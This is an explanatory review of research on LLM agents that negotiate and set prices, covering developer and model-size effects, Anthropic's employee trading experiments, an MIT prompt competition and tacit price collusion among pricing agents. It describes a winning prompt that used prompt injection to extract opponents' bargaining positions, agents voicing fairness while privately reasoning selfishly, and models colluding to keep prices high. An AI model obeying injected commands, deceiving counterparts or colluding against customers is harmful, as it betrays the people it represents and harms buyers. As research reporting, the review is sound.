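*When LLM Agents Negotiate* mainly argues that a model's developer is a better predictor of who gains than its capability rank. The self-play averages support this. A rough calculation from those averages and the overall spread of results suggests that the developer accounts for about 13% of the variation in the buyer's share, and the capability tier for about 3%. Much of the developer's 13% comes from one model, Qwen3-Max.

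Cross-play included only one model from each developer, so the results can't separate the effect of Google's training from the particular strengths of Gemini 3 Pro. No weaker model from one developer negotiated with a stronger model from another, which would have tested one explanation against the other.

Liang and Xu argue that Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show that a developer's profile overrides capability. That assumes Qwen3-Max was as capable a seller as the other two flagships, and it may not have been. Its sales to GPT-5.2 captured 92% of the possible surplus and its sales to Gemini captured 94%, while the other four pairings captured 98% or more. It was also the seller in all three loss-making deals in cross-play.

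When two models came from the same developer, the more capable one won. GPT-5.2 took 52% when buying from GPT-5-mini and 65% when selling to it. Its average of 59% was the same as Gemini's against Qwen3-Max and higher than Gemini's against GPT-5.2.

The smaller models' profiles also changed with the retail price. When Liang and Xu raised it from $60 to $120, the average buyer's share in OpenAI self-play rose from 40% to 53%. The share rose only from 38% to 41% for GPT-5.2, but from 40% to 67% for GPT-4o-mini. A company choosing an agent would learn more from testing the exact model than from knowing its developer. Liang and Xu expect the surplus shares to change with new versions, and they tested no models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

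### Bargaining without words

Liang and Xu repeated the self-play experiment with numerical offers and no messages. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the captured surplus fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and negotiations took slightly longer.

Removing messages barely changed the buyer's average share, because the effects on different models cancelled out. The share rose from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini, so messages had helped those models more as sellers. It fell from 51% to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 54% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro, where messages had helped buyers. The other five models showed no clear change.

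Liang and Xu conclude that the developers' profiles persist without language. This holds for the flagship models, where OpenAI's buyers took 41%, Google's 50% and Alibaba's 91%. But averaged over all three tiers, OpenAI's buyers now took 52% and Google's 46%, which reverses their order.

Google's agents also appealed to fairness while reasoning in purely selfish terms more often than OpenAI's agents did. They did so in 63% of their turns as buyers and 73% as sellers, compared with 39% in both roles for OpenAI's agents. These labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared the agents' messages to each other with their private reasoning. Liang and Xu treat the labels as exploratory because they did not validate them against human judgments.

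When models negotiate without words, they may rely more on obvious numbers. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models bargained over a price by exchanging only numbers, and only prices between $225,000 and $235,000 suited both sides. Every model buyer opened at exactly $225,000, while human negotiators opened near the middle.

### Patience as an instruction

In self-play, buyers took 71% of the surplus when they were patient and the seller was impatient, and 40% in the opposite case. Patience increased the buyer's share, as predicted, but the splits were much closer to even than the predicted 91% and 13%.

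Liang and Xu report that patience explains 90% of the variation in division that their design produced. This makes patience sound more decisive than it was, because the four factors they analysed (patience, capability tier, strength of demand and who made the first offer) together explain only 15.4% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 13.8 of those 15.4 percentage points. Their analysis leaves out the developer. In the rough calculation that attributed 13% of the variation to the developer, which also includes loss-making deals, patience accounts for about 10%.

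Patience is still unusually easy to change, because the principal can write any discount factor into the prompt. When each round really cost the principal 10% of its profit, a true factor of 0.9, every seller model did best on average with the true factor in its prompt. Five of the nine buyer models did better with a prompt that made them less patient, and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more per deal with a factor of 0.7. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine seller models did better with 0.9 in the prompt.

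These gains are probably too optimistic, since Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results. The agents also accepted each other's stated patience as fact. In a real market, a principal could exaggerate its patience, and its rival would have good reason to doubt the figure. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, however, a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations found that human buyers who were more patient did pay lower prices.

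Many commercial systems give their agents no discount factor. When Liang and Xu removed it from the prompt, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. The developers' ranking stayed the same, with buyers taking 40% for OpenAI, 49% for Google and 73% for Alibaba.

### Knowing what the other side wants

The agents in these experiments often recognised how the game worked but did not act on it. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the two ideal order sizes, instead of designing an offer that would reveal the buyer's demand. Buyers with strong demand sometimes pretended to have weak demand, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when the bluff is most useful in theory.

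An agent may bargain badly because it misjudges the other side or because it doesn't use what it knows. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by testing 13 models against a scripted opponent whose hidden limit, urgency and attitude are known to the researchers. An agent can be left to infer these, given the correct probabilities, or told the true values. If it knows the true values and still earns less than the best possible strategy would, it is failing to use what it knows. The leading models closed nearly all the available deals but differed in how much surplus they took and how accurately they judged the opponent.

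*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often understand the other side well but gain little from it. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on how to exploit them. In their private reasoning, the agents given this list usually identified the priorities correctly.

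When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable contract and 1 is the ideal, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained 0.07, and the seller lost about 0.02, a loss too small to distinguish from chance.

Sellers tended to concede terms to buyers without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended mainly on the first price proposed, and only weakly on how important price was to either side.

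Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent, before each offer, to write down what it would give and what it wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient, and informed agents failed to agree in 20% of trials, up from 13%. In one case, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller ignored that proposal and offered accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000.

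The prompt may have made the agents too willing to concede. It told them that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above their reservation value, which was the value of the worst permitted contract, was better than no deal. But both sides had these instructions, so they don't explain why sellers gave away more than buyers. Qwen3-Max also did poorly as a seller in Liang and Xu's experiment. DeepSeek-R1's sellers similarly conceded without getting anything in return, however, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to Alibaba's training.

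## Markets among Anthropic employees, where some people had a weaker agent

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) were all Claude models and varied only in capability tier, so differences between developers can't explain its results. For one week in December 2025, the agents bought and sold the belongings of employees in the company's San Francisco office. In parts of the experiment, each person's agent ran on a randomly chosen model, either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Both models belong to the same generation, which makes this a cleaner comparison of tiers than one between GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o-mini, for example.

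### Four copies of one market

Claude interviewed each of the 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, where software picked at random which agent went next. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. Unlike the agents in the five-model tournament, these agents had no special commands for making offers and reached their agreements in ordinary language.

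Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. Two used only Opus, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku instead. Only one version led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which one, or how the versions differed, until they completed a survey about the results of all four.

The real market turned out to be one of the all-Opus versions. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from over 500 listed items. The deals in the mixed markets were never carried out, so nobody actually sold a possession cheaply because of Haiku.

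### What Haiku would have cost

People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus's listings were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, though that difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic used all 782 deals from the four markets to estimate how the price of the same item changed with the models representing the buyer and seller. Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05 across the four markets and about $21.50 in the real one, so each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price. Half of the items sold for $12 or less, and for those the gaps would matter more. Participants averaged between five and six deals per market, counting both sales and purchases. Over five deals, Haiku would have cost its user about $13, not counting the deals it failed to make.

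An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku, and the same person's agent was the buyer both times. In the Opus sale, the seller suggested $75, the buyer offered $55, and they agreed on the midpoint. The ruby sales show the same benefit from a high opening price as o3's sales in the tournament, but Anthropic chose both the ruby and the bike as illustrations, and the gaps between their Opus and Haiku prices are around ten times the average.

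The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keener buyers rather than haggling better. Anthropic acknowledges that this could inflate its estimates. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sold items to Haiku for $24.18 on average and to other Opus agents for $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that Anthropic attributed to the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

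Even the smaller estimate is large compared with the effect in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where buyers with weaker models paid only 1% to 2% more for cars, electronics and houses. Both agents in that experiment knew the retail price. A ten-year-old bike with a faulty latch has no obvious price, so a skilled negotiator probably has more influence over what it sells for.

In Affonso's games, the small Haiku models cooperated less often than the larger Claude models, so Haiku's losses in the employee markets don't seem to come from cooperating too much.

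### Why people didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This is fairly weak evidence that people didn't notice when they had a weaker agent. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings are more convincing,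 because they were practically identical.

A bad price is hard to recognise without a better one to compare it with. The ruby's owner couldn't tell from a $35 sale that another agent could have got $65. Participants in Project Deal had more information than ordinary customers would, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. But the markets also differed in which goods were sold, and someone who badly wants a snowboard will probably prefer the market in which they got one, even if their agent paid a few dollars too much.

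Other failures are much easier to see. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent paid $900. That buyer can spot the mistake by comparing the price with the budget. A Haiku user whose agent stayed within every limit would have to rerun the negotiation with a different model, as Anthropic did, to see whether Haiku had got them a worse deal. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

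### Asking for a tough negotiator

Some participants wanted their agents to be friendly to colleagues, while others asked for hard bargaining and very low opening bids. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and label which people had asked for aggression. Sellers who had asked for it got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the remaining gain was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who had asked for aggression paid no less than other buyers.

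The agents followed their instructions. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act through whole negotiations. In the one for the folding bike, it described itself weeping and taking off its hat, but still paid $65.

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the experiment was much better at detecting an effect of the model. Anthropic assigned models at random and could compare the same person's results with Opus and with Haiku. It didn't assign instructions, so it had to compare different people, who were selling different things. Aggressive instructions had an estimated effect of 5.2 percentage points on an item's chance of selling, not far from Opus's 6.6 points, but the estimate for instructions was far less certain. The asking price was also an instruction, and higher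 asking prices may have brought in more money, or the people who set them may have owned better things.

### Books in six offices

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, tested the instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books to each other, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

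Each participant also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agents had understood their taste. Agents agreed with the people they represented about which book was better in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the possible 45, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented. Project Deal had run into the same problem. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard that suited his taste but was exactly the one he already owned. A stronger model can negotiate a better price, but it still needs to be told what the person already has.

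Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because Anthropic chose the instructions itself and could change them while keeping the people and books the same.

### A competition between prompts

A tournament run by MIT researchers seems to show the opposite. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked participants around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents and had every agent negotiate with every other. The early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants. The final version, published in PNAS in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

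In the early version, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so any difference between agents had to come from their prompts or from chance. Vaccaro and colleagues chose this model partly because it had followed prompts more faithfully in pilot tests than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. That suited a prompt-writing competition, but it probably made the prompts matter more than they would have with another model. GPT-4o-mini is sensitive to other inputs too. In the supply-contract experiment, removing messages changed its results far more than it changed GPT-5.2's.

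The agents negotiated over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warm agents reached more deals. In the negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points overall, even though they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less total value. According to MIT Sloan's article, aggressive agents were more likely to end up with no deal.

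Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and takes 45% of the surplus in each, while a dominant agent closes 70% and takes 55%. The warm agent gets 40.5% of all the surplus on offer and the dominant agent gets 38.5%. If the dominant agent closed 80%, it would get 44%, more than the warm agent. Training Bergemann and colleagues' larger Qwen model to hold out for more made it lose half of its deals, so it failed in the same way as the dominant agent that closed 70%.

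People wrote their own prompts, so the prompts that scored as warm may also have been better in other ways. The opposing agents, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, rated their own satisfaction, though their ratings correlated moderately with those of human negotiators (0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Inject+Voss, the prompt that claimed the most value, was not warm and exploited its opponents directly. It used prompt injection, which means placing commands in a message so that the model reading it follows them instead of its own instructions. The commands got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse than the position it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction, which kept it from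 winning overall.

The overall winning agent was prompted to work through its goals, the value of each item, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this analysis from its opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked above at least 93% of agents for the value it claimed, the value it created and the satisfaction of its opponents.

### When a stronger model wins

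Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends on how much an experiment varies each. Project Deal compared Anthropic's best model with its smallest, but the instructions it analysed differed mainly in tone. The MIT competition used one model throughout and let hundreds of people try any prompt they liked, including an attack on the other agent, so the two results can both be true. A direct test would give Haiku the competition's winning prompt and set it against Opus with an ordinary prompt.

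When both models came from the same developer, the stronger one has usually won. Opus got better prices than Haiku, o3 beat GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5-mini. Strength predicts results less reliably across developers. Qwen3-Max, for example, sold badly even though it was a flagship model. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining score, except among Google's Gemini models.

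A stronger model also does little to offset a weak bargaining position. In the same experiments, buyers did worse against a monopoly seller, whichever model they used. Stronger models do avoid losses more reliably. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, almost all losses came from the lowest tier of models.

A model's quality may matter most when it is deciding whether to grant a request. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) covers 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something that another held, with every agent playing both roles. The holder's identity explained 22% of the outcome and the asker's explained 4%, after the analysis left out the agents most likely to exaggerate the gap. If so, a company would benefit more from using a strong model to approve refunds than to request them.

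### When instructions matter more

Instructions have had their largest effects when they gave an agent new information or a new procedure. Stating patience in the instructions changed the split in the supply-contract experiment, and private steps for tracking offers and planning changed the ranking in Zhu and colleagues' *PieArena*. Adding a procedure doesn't always help, though. When Cosentino and colleagues made agents spell out their trades, the deals were no more efficient.

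The effect of tone is harder to judge. Tone made a measurable difference in the MIT competition, but Anthropic detected none in Project Deal. The competition had several hundred times as many negotiations as the real market had deals, so much smaller effects could be detected there. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

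Some instructions work only against certain models. Inject+Voss succeeded because GPT-4o-mini obeyed commands in an opponent's message. An agent that ignored such commands would reveal nothing in response to the injection, and Inject+Voss would have to rely on ordinary bargaining from the rest of its prompt.

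## Pricing in markets where each seller runs a different model

In most of the negotiations described so far, one agent gained at the other's expense. Agents that set prices for competing shops can all gain by colluding, because their customers pay the higher prices. The sellers in the following experiments never exchanged messages, so any collusion was tacit. Agents in some simulated vending businesses, by contrast, can write to their rivals.

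### GPT-4 against a copy of itself

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

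One version of the instructions included a warning not to undermine profitability. The other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price with both versions, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. With the second, prices averaged 1.69. Agents given the first version consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether lower prices sell more, so the statement in the second version changed GPT-4's behavior without giving it new information.

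The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning about price wars, the agent's next price rose by about four cents on average. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

They also gave the two firms different versions of the instructions. The agent with the first version charged more and earned less than its rival, although both were GPT-4. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with two copies of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, both using the first version of the instructions and a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

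### Four sellers from four developers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) expanded this market to four sellers so that models from four developers could compete at once. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its developer's cheapest model, and Lee set its reasoning to the lowest available level. Below, "Gemini", "Claude", "GPT" and "DeepSeek" refer to these small models.

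Lee tested 11 kinds of market: four with a single model, six with two sellers running one model and two running another, and one with all four models. Each kind ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the results cover the last 50 periods. The agents knew their unit cost was 1 and could charge anything from 0 to 5. They saw the last 20 periods of prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave themselves a short plan and a short insight. They did not know how demand worked or how long the game would last.

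Demand follows a standard formula, in which each seller's price *p* gives it a weight *w*:

*w* = exp(4 × (2 − *p*))

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A seller's share of the customers, *q*, is its own weight divided by the four sellers' weights plus 1:

*q* = *w* / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + 1)

The added 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The seller's profit per period is (*p* − 1) × *q*. Cutting a price by ten cents multiplies the seller's weight by about 1.5, so small price differences move many customers, but even the most expensive seller keeps some.

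The competitive price is 1.33. If all four sellers charge it, none can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.08 per period. The monopoly price, which gives the four sellers the highest combined profit, is 2.05. At that price, about 24% of customers buy nothing, but each seller earns 0.20 per period.

The collusion index shows where the average profit falls between those two levels:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

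In markets with four Claude sellers, the sellers earned a total profit of 0.706 per period, or 0.1765 each. The index, calculated with unrounded benchmarks, is (0.1765 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.79, which means they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

### The temptation to undercut

A high price is hard to maintain because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose four sellers all charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50. Its share of customers rises from 19% to 68%, and its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

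Whether the cut pays depends on what happens next. Suppose the rivals retaliate by charging the competitive price forever, so that everyone earns 0.08 from the next period on. With a discount factor of *d* per period, as in the supply-contract experiment, the two choices are worth:

hold the price: 0.20 / (1 − *d*)
cut the price: 0.34 + 0.08 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

At a discount factor of 0.9, holding the price is worth 2.00 and cutting it is worth 1.06. At 0.4, holding is worth 0.33 and cutting 0.39. The two are equal when the discount factor *d* is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, so any seller with a higher discount factor does better by holding. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same kind of threshold for two sellers and show that both must be patient enough to meet it.

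Under the demand formula, a seller earns the highest one-period profit, 0.355, by cutting its price to about 1.60 rather than 1.50. Using that profit raises the threshold to 0.56.

Lee's agents had no discount factor and were told to maximize total long-run profit. A rational seller with that goal would hold the high price if it expected rivals to retaliate permanently against a price cut, but would undercut them every period if they never retaliated.

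### Markets with a single model

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

Lee counted prices as settled if they changed in no more than five of the last 50 periods. Claude sellers usually agreed on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 periods. Profits ended near the monopoly level in 17 of the 20 Claude markets.

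Gemini sellers also settled quickly, but sometimes at a price that earned them little. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 markets all of them stayed there. Under the demand formula, about 93% of customers buy nothing at that price and each seller earns 0.034, which is less than half the competitive profit and gives an index of about −0.40. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

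The DeepSeek markets had an average index of 0.24, but their outcomes split into two groups. Half ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, while the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

In 14 of GPT's markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where sellers lost most of their customers, and in two they fell below cost. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals, so GPT's negative index isn't evidence that they competed hard. Customers in GPT-5 Nano's markets were worse off than under a monopoly, even though it was the least cooperative of 25 models in Affonso's games. Customers in Gemini's markets were also worse off than under a monopoly, because of the four markets that got stuck at 3.00.

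How often a model mentioned price wars doesn't explain these differences. DeepSeek mentioned them in 53% of its notes and Claude in only 4%, yet Claude colluded far more. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, concern about price wars raised GPT-4's prices, but a model can also write about a price war while it is in one.

### Mixing developers

This table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models. If mixing had no effect of its own, the first two columns would be about equal.

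| Models | Collusion index | Average of their single-model markets | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
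| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for pairs of sellers choosing quantities instead of prices.

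All three pairings that included Gemini colluded more than the single-model average, while the three without it colluded less. Lee attributes this to Gemini's opening price and the price at which it settled. Gemini started at 3.00, changed its price in half of the next 29 periods, and then rarely changed it, usually settling at a higher level than the other models. Its partners often settled at that level too.

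A high opening price does not by itself keep prices high. DeepSeek's sellers opened at 2.74 on average, above Claude's fixed opening of 2.50, but lost this early advantage by cutting their prices so often. During the first 30 periods, DeepSeek answered 63% of new undercuts with a cut of its own. In markets with Claude, it pulled the price down before Claude stopped adjusting its own.

The market with all four models had a Gemini seller, but prices ended up close to the competitive level. Gemini may be able to keep prices high only when a second seller also charges high prices, or the single GPT seller may have brought prices down. Lee did not test markets with three sellers from one developer and one from another, which would help distinguish these explanations.

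GPT kept prices from settling. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without a GPT seller but in only 11 of 100 runs with one. GPT kept moving its price slightly toward its rivals' prices, they reacted, and GPT moved again. In markets without GPT, prices settled about as often with two models as with one, so having different developers did not by itself make prices unstable.

The evidence for the individual mixing effects is weaker. None of the seven is statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the drop in the four-model market passes a second test. The small increase for Gemini and GPT is especially doubtful because the effect was a decrease of 0.30 in the first ten runs and an increase of 0.43 in the next ten. The effect of GPT on settling is much larger and easier to trust.

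### Why the price-raiser collects least

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Under the demand formula, if every seller had charged its model's average price, a DeepSeek seller would have made 7% less on each sale than a Gemini seller but had 27% more customers. Its profit would have been 0.197, compared with 0.167 for the Gemini seller. That difference is about a quarter of the gap between monopoly and competitive profits.

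Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Of the three models that colluded, Gemini raised prices the most and earned the least. Lee reports the same order in the four-model market, but Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the figures for that market, at 0.16 to 0.12, with Gemini at 0.09 and GPT at −0.29.

Economists have long predicted that sellers who lead prices upward will earn less than those who follow. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, a group of leaders sets a high price and a competitive fringe of smaller sellers accepts it. The leaders must sell less than they would like to keep the price up. The smaller sellers can sell as much as they want at that price, so each earns more than a leader. In Lee's markets, the followers could also charge slightly less than the leaders, which increased their advantage.

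Leading a price increase can still be worthwhile. The average index was 0.24 in a market of four DeepSeek sellers, but in a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers it was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. These figures suggest that if two firms in an all-DeepSeek market switched to Gemini, they would more than double their share of the extra profit, and their rivals would gain even more without switching. A law that penalized whichever firm raised the price would therefore penalize the seller that benefited least.

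The lower-priced seller earns more almost automatically when prices are near the monopoly level, but this doesn't explain why Gemini usually didn't lower its own price when a rival undercut it. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts with a price cut, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek.

Inertia may explain this better than deliberate leadership. At the average prices above, one Gemini seller that matched DeepSeek's 1.79 would have earned about 12% more in that period. Staying at 1.85 made sense only if matching would have set off further cuts, and Lee's data don't show whether Gemini's pricing reflected that risk.

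The low rates of retaliation also mean that the usual theory of collusion fits these markets poorly. In the calculation with the 0.54 threshold, sellers hold their prices because they expect punishment to be certain and permanent. Here punishment was uncertain, but most sellers still made only small cuts. If three Gemini rivals each had an independent 22% chance of responding, an undercutter would face at least one retaliatory cut about half the time. Lee did not measure whether a large cut, such as to 1.50, would provoke a stronger response. If it wouldn't, a more calculating rival could take much more from Gemini and Claude than DeepSeek did.

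### Differences in patience, data and algorithms

Keppo and colleagues tested other ways two sellers can differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and ran each combination ten times. The market had two sellers and used the same demand formula as Lee's, so the competitive price was again 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

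| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient sellers | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One with rival's price history, one without | 1.58 | 7% |
| One language model, one fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| One language model, one adapting Q-learning program | 1.58 | 8% |
| One large model, one small model | 1.78 | 21% |

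The prompts gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers a factor of 0, which means ignoring future profits. An impatient seller has no reason to give up a price cut that raises its immediate profit, and the patient seller responded by lowering its own price. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller settled near 1.65 and the impatient one near 1.60. The demand formula gives the impatient seller about 13% more profit at those prices, so the higher-priced seller earned less here too.

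Milder instructions about patience may have little effect on prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit to later profit, its average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. GPT-4 also mentioned price wars more often in its notes, perhaps because the instruction drew its attention to the future.

A seller that couldn't see its rival's past prices could not tell when the rival was offering to raise prices. In one run, this seller stayed at 1.60 while its better-informed rival tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55.

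Q-learning programs learn by trial and error which price has earned the most after each combination of recent prices. Their prices kept jumping, and the language model's attempts to hold a steady price had no effect on them. Prices did not settle in any of the 20 runs with Q-learning.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely reduced the final price, but prices took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. In the run described in detail, the larger model held a steady price while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed it. The larger model, which had led the price up, then dropped to 1.75 while the smaller one stayed near 1.80. In Lee's mixed markets, by contrast, Gemini's average price stayed above Claude's and DeepSeek's.

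Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, whereas Lee finds that mixing models often has no such effect, but the two studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues mostly changed sellers' goals or information, both of which affect whether keeping prices high is worthwhile. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model, so every market could in principle settle on a high price, and whether it did depended on how the models tended to behave. The comparison between large and small models also changed only the model, and collusion persisted there too.

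The Q-learning result closely resembles what happened in Lee's GPT markets, where two GPT sellers out of four were nearly always enough to keep prices from settling. Switching to another developer's model can therefore disrupt collusion if the new model behaves erratically, but it can make collusion easier if the new model tends to pick a high price and stay there. Keppo and colleagues never paired models from different developers, so their result on model size doesn't show that such pairs are harmless.

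A follow-up by Keppo and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini further weakens the case that collusion is fragile. Two patient copies charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. When one was impatient, the average fell to 2.00, which they count as weaker collusion. But customers buy so little at 2.31 that profits fall. If both sellers charge the average price, the collusion index is about 0.14 at 2.31 and 0.96 at 2.00. By that measure, the difference in patience lowered the price but helped the sellers reach almost full monopoly profit. Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion had a much clearer effect, and in most combinations its prices fell almost to cost.

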